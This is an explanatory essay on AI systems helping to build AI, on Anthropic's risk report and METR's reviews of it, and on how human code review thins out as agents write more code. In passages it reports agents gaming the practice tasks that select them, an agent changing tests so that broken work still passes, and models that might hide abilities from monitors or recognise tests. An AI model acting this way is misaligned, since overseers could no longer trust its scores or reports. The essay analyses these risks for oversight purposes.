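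When a builder can edit its own checks, a rising score is weak evidence that the work has improved, because the checks may have become easier instead. A person, Sumner, changed the instructions of Bun's reviewers and could tell whether the change made review stricter. In an automatic loop, something outside the builder has to make that judgment.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests adding a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. The system's archive also records every change, so people can trace when a shortcut first appeared and which agents inherited it. The hyperagents ran in sealed containers without general internet access and had no access to the final test tasks. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that these measures don't stop an agent from gaming the tasks it practices on. Hidden tests can reveal that the practice scores were misleading, but only after the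 system has used those scores to select agents.

The researchers describe the fixed evaluation as both a safeguard and a limitation. They have begun to let agents change the rule for choosing parents, and they consider letting agents change the evaluation a promising next step. That step seems much harder to justify. Agents could find better tasks to practice on, but people would still need a measurement that the agents couldn't influence to tell whether the new tasks were better.

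A check can also fail when the builder has no access to it. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning it acts against what its developers want.

### AI companies already build AI with AI

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, presumably including much of the code for training and testing new models. People still choose the goals, and no company has described a product with a closed loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. But each generation of models helps to build the next, and this process changes the language model as well as the harness.

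The models' share of the work is hard to determine. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's statement that Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the critic at length and, by Mowshowitz's account, treated this item as ordinary business. The figure is secondhand, and its significance depends heavily on what "leads" means.

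METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

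The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. The concern is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's account of how it weighed the missing evidence.

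### METR accepts Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to July 15, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls "Model 2". The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous rating.

Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly. It also considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, deliberately difficult training experiments, and tests of the current models. Its safeguards include sandboxes, automatic monitoring of what models do inside the company, and review of pull requests. Anthropic claims that these safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases of misbehavior it considers.

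These layers aren't fully independent, so the argument might not survive the failure of one. A model with stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes could also do better at tests of its behavior and be harder to monitor. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company thinks.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

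The reviewers considered the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This objection is serious because a method that would find low risk even when the risk was high can't show that it is low. The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

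An argument that rests on limited capability gets weaker as models improve. To keep using it, a company would have to show that each new model still couldn't do serious harm. Otherwise the company would have to rely on the monitoring and alignment evidence that METR found inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal report, so they may not have known about other safeguards. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part, but it removed nothing. Its comments before publication led to minor wording changes and improvements in METR's method, but did not change METR's conclusions. Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for its future reviews.

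METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring about a different risk. Anthropic's February report put the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research at "very low", based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such research.

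By the summer, the margin had narrowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Better access would help evaluators, but they would still need to know what to measure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the benchmarks. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that researchers can work out standards before anyone is asked to certify that a company meets them. After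 a series of misalignment incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to work on safety.

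## What human reviewers can still check

Ordinary software companies must also decide how closely people should check what agents write. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company then let outside researchers study its records, which show what happened to code review as output grew.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer, set no limit on AI spending, and roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests that month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the higher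 count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The researchers estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer's change in output with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. They could do this because developers had started using AI in different months. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, or 1.3 times as many, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, or 1.1 times as many. The estimated effect of AI is 1.3 ÷ 1.1, an increase of about 18 percent.

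By this estimate, AI had raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose 12 percent when developers first used AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The remainder of the doubling happened for everyone at once, so the researchers can't tell whether AI caused it. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

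### More changes and fewer comments

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
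| A review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of unreviewed pull requests grew more than these percentages suggest, because the total grew too. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. People did more reviewing than before, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. A reviewer may approve silently after reading the code carefully and finding nothing wrong, but the records can't show whether that happened.

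Among the changes that people did review, pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues suspect they were mostly waiting for busy reviewers.

Among changes that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours from start to finish at the peak, up from about 63 hours before output started to rise. In 2026 it was still around 73 hours. The company's overall delays shrank mainly because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

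AI review reached the whole company at about the same time, so the researchers couldn't compare developers who had it with developers who didn't. The figures show how review changed but don't prove that AI caused all of the change.

### A steady share of reverts can hide more faults

A revert undoes a change after the merge. If weaker review had let many more faults through, one might expect more reverts, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. This is some evidence that quality held up, but the share could stay the same while the code got worse, as in this invented example:

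| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 40 (4%) | 120 (6%) |
| Faulty changes that someone notices and reverts | 20 | 40 |
| Share of changes reverted | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty changes left in the code | 20 | 80 |

Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and people who read less code may notice fewer faults. Developers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At the company, bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

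He et al. checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes unusually often. Within a week of merging one, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these authors may have been busier overall. The researchers conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop. That seems fair, but they had no records of outages, and a design that makes later work harder might not cause a revert for years.

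### Code grows much faster than releases

People do more than review code before software reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of work by more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the increase at each stage about half a year after a developer started using the tool.

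| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |
| Agents that work alone | 658% | 34% | 72% | Not measured |
| All three together | 1,628% | 180% | 148% | 30% |

This study found that, without the agents that work alone, commits rose by about 145 percent, nearly five times as much as releases, which rose by 30 percent. The usual summary puts the rise in coding activity at up to 180 percent, but that figure includes those agents. The release figure leaves them out because they can't publish a release and the researchers didn't estimate their indirect effect.

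Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this work, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. For a single stage in which code and human work count equally, that gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work have equal weights and both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and any further increase in code adds less than 0.1 percent. The equal weights are only an illustration, and the researchers' model has several such stages in a row.

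Human bottlenecks may not explain the whole gap, since a team that publishes on a fixed schedule could put more into each release. But the study found little sign that users benefited from the extra code. In four large app marketplaces, developers were publishing more apps, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them. The data exclude software that companies build for their own use.

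### Maintainers reject code that passes the tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares human review with tests, which a team might hope to rely on if people can't review everything. Four maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

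The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 percent. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this human baseline, so a model would score 50 percent if maintainers accepted 34 percent of its changes.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all the study's benchmark tasks, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the tests did. Some rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem, and others broke something else. Many worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did.

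The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human contributors can usually respond to objections. But it also favored them, because the maintainers ignored missing tests. The maintainers had no automatic checks to help them. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems.

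### Newer models still write code that maintainers would refuse

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objects that the study therefore misses a noticeable jump in quality with Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later benchmark that covers some newer models. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 difficult tasks and specified what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero, and an acceptable one can still lose points for matters such as style. In June 2026, the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on all the tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50.

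The share of solutions that maintainers would accept must be at least as high as the June FrontierCode score, because an acceptable solution can score less than full marks. The tasks are harder than METR's, so we can't measure the improvement by comparing the two results. Cognition, which built the benchmark, sells coding agents. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the public leaderboard now uses version 2.0, so the June scores can't be used to judge the newest models.

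One of the tasks shows why a maintainer may object to code that works. The model had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. When a warning had several lines, Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users see the same message either way, but if someone later changes the function to save warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will be saved.

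Other studies also find that newer models solve more problems without closing this gap. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) compares earlier and later models from Anthropic and DeepSeek. On tasks that both generations solved, the later models' code was not consistently better on measures such as maintainability and speed.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) tests three generations of Claude on security repairs. The newer models were very good at stopping the known attack, but about one in three of the repairs that stopped it would have failed the developers' own tests. Some of those failures may be unfair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from old pull requests can reject good solutions because they were written for one particular change.

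### Reading a million lines would take 1.7 years

One person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 3,364 hours, or 1.7 years of full-time work, to read the Rust translation of Bun. Keeping up with the agents would have taken about 38 people, each reading eight hours a day.

The same calculation gives a less extreme result for the company in He and colleagues' study. The average developer there changed 5,246 lines a month before the target and 12,505 in April 2026. If every line needed one reader, each developer would have to spend about 42 hours a month reading colleagues' code, up from 17. That is possible, but it is about a quarter of a developer's working time, and output is still growing.

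### What people miss when they check less

Human reviewers can inspect something shorter than the whole code, for example when agents add a page where a shop's customers can download their invoices.

| What people inspect | A fault they could find | A fault they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | Nobody decided what the invoice for a refunded order should show | The code adds tax twice, although the specification is correct |
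| A random sample of changes | Agents keep copying the tax calculation instead of reusing it | One change outside the sample lets customers open each other's invoices |
| Only the high-risk code | The login code accepts an expired password | A change to the page's layout hides the download button on phones |
| The running product | An ordinary invoice shows the wrong total | A second copy of the tax calculation will be wrong when the tax rate changes |

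Reading the specification is the quickest check for a reviewer and the best way to catch a wrong goal before agents build on it. But a reviewer can easily overlook a missing rule, and a separate check has to show that the code follows the specification.

Reading a random sample of changes usually reveals common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose agents make 500 changes and a person carefully reads a random 50. If 25 of the 500 contain the same bad habit, the reviewer has a more than 90 percent chance of seeing it. If only five contain a serious fault, the chance of seeing any of them is 41 percent, and a reviewer who finds one will probably miss the others. A team should therefore use samples to improve the agents' instructions, not to decide whether a release is safe.

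Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, recommends that people read the riskiest code, because they can't realistically read all of it. This depends on knowing where the risk is. In Osmani's example, an agent has to add GitHub to a site's login options, but the page has room for only three, so the agent drops one that customers use. The tests still pass if the agent has changed them too. A person who reads only the password-checking code would miss the problem, because it began with the layout. Osmani and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that nobody reads anymore.

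A person who tries the login page would probably notice the missing option. Using the product is a good way to check whether it does what people want, but it reveals little about how the code is organized. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) notes that a change can pass its tests while duplicating logic or spreading a small feature across unrelated parts of a program. Critics of StrongDM's method also pointed out that a tester may never try what an attacker would.

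These methods miss different faults, so it makes sense to combine them. A rare fault in ordinary-looking code could still get past all four.

### Approving a change without understanding it

People who stop reading code may also lose the ability to repair it. Osmani merged a feature for marking favorites after the tests passed and it seemed to work in the browser. A couple of days later he wanted to fix what happened when a user tapped the icon, but he couldn't explain how the feature worked. He had to go through it step by step before he could guide the agent. The fault was small and he had time, but HumanLayer's engineers had to relearn their code during an outage.

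He and colleagues cite mixed evidence about AI-assisted development. Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2026) found that AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code and their sense of owning it. In a controlled experiment, Borg and colleagues (2026) found no sign that code written with AI help was harder for other developers to take over and develop further. The two results are compatible, because clear code can be easy for a newcomer to change even if its author never understood it well. But the second result is only mildly reassuring about emergencies, because diagnosing a fault while customers wait is harder than changing a program calmly.

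### Was line-by-line review ever any good?

Some engineers think teams lose little by giving up line-by-line review. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford titled a 2015 paper *Code reviews do not find bugs*. At the company that He and colleagues studied, even before the target, reviewers had commented on only 39 percent of pull requests and approved about half without comment. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, so a review's outcome seems to depend a lot on who does it and when.

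Review does catch some faults, though. The same maintainers found AI changes that had passed the tests but failed to fix the problem or broke other code. The maintainers were also less inconsistent than their verdicts suggest. On average, they judged the human changes to be about 90 percent of the way to acceptable, so many of their objections must have been minor.

The stronger argument for reading code is that review also spreads knowledge through a team. A test result can show that a feature works today, but nobody learns from it how to repair the feature when it breaks. Osmani wants a person to own whatever a team releases, and reading the code makes that ownership more than a formality for someone who would otherwise silently approve dozens of changes.

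A team that can't read all the code should still read enough for someone to understand each important part of the program. Before a large merge, the team could test this by asking the person responsible to explain, without an agent's help, how the new code works and where they would look first if it failed.
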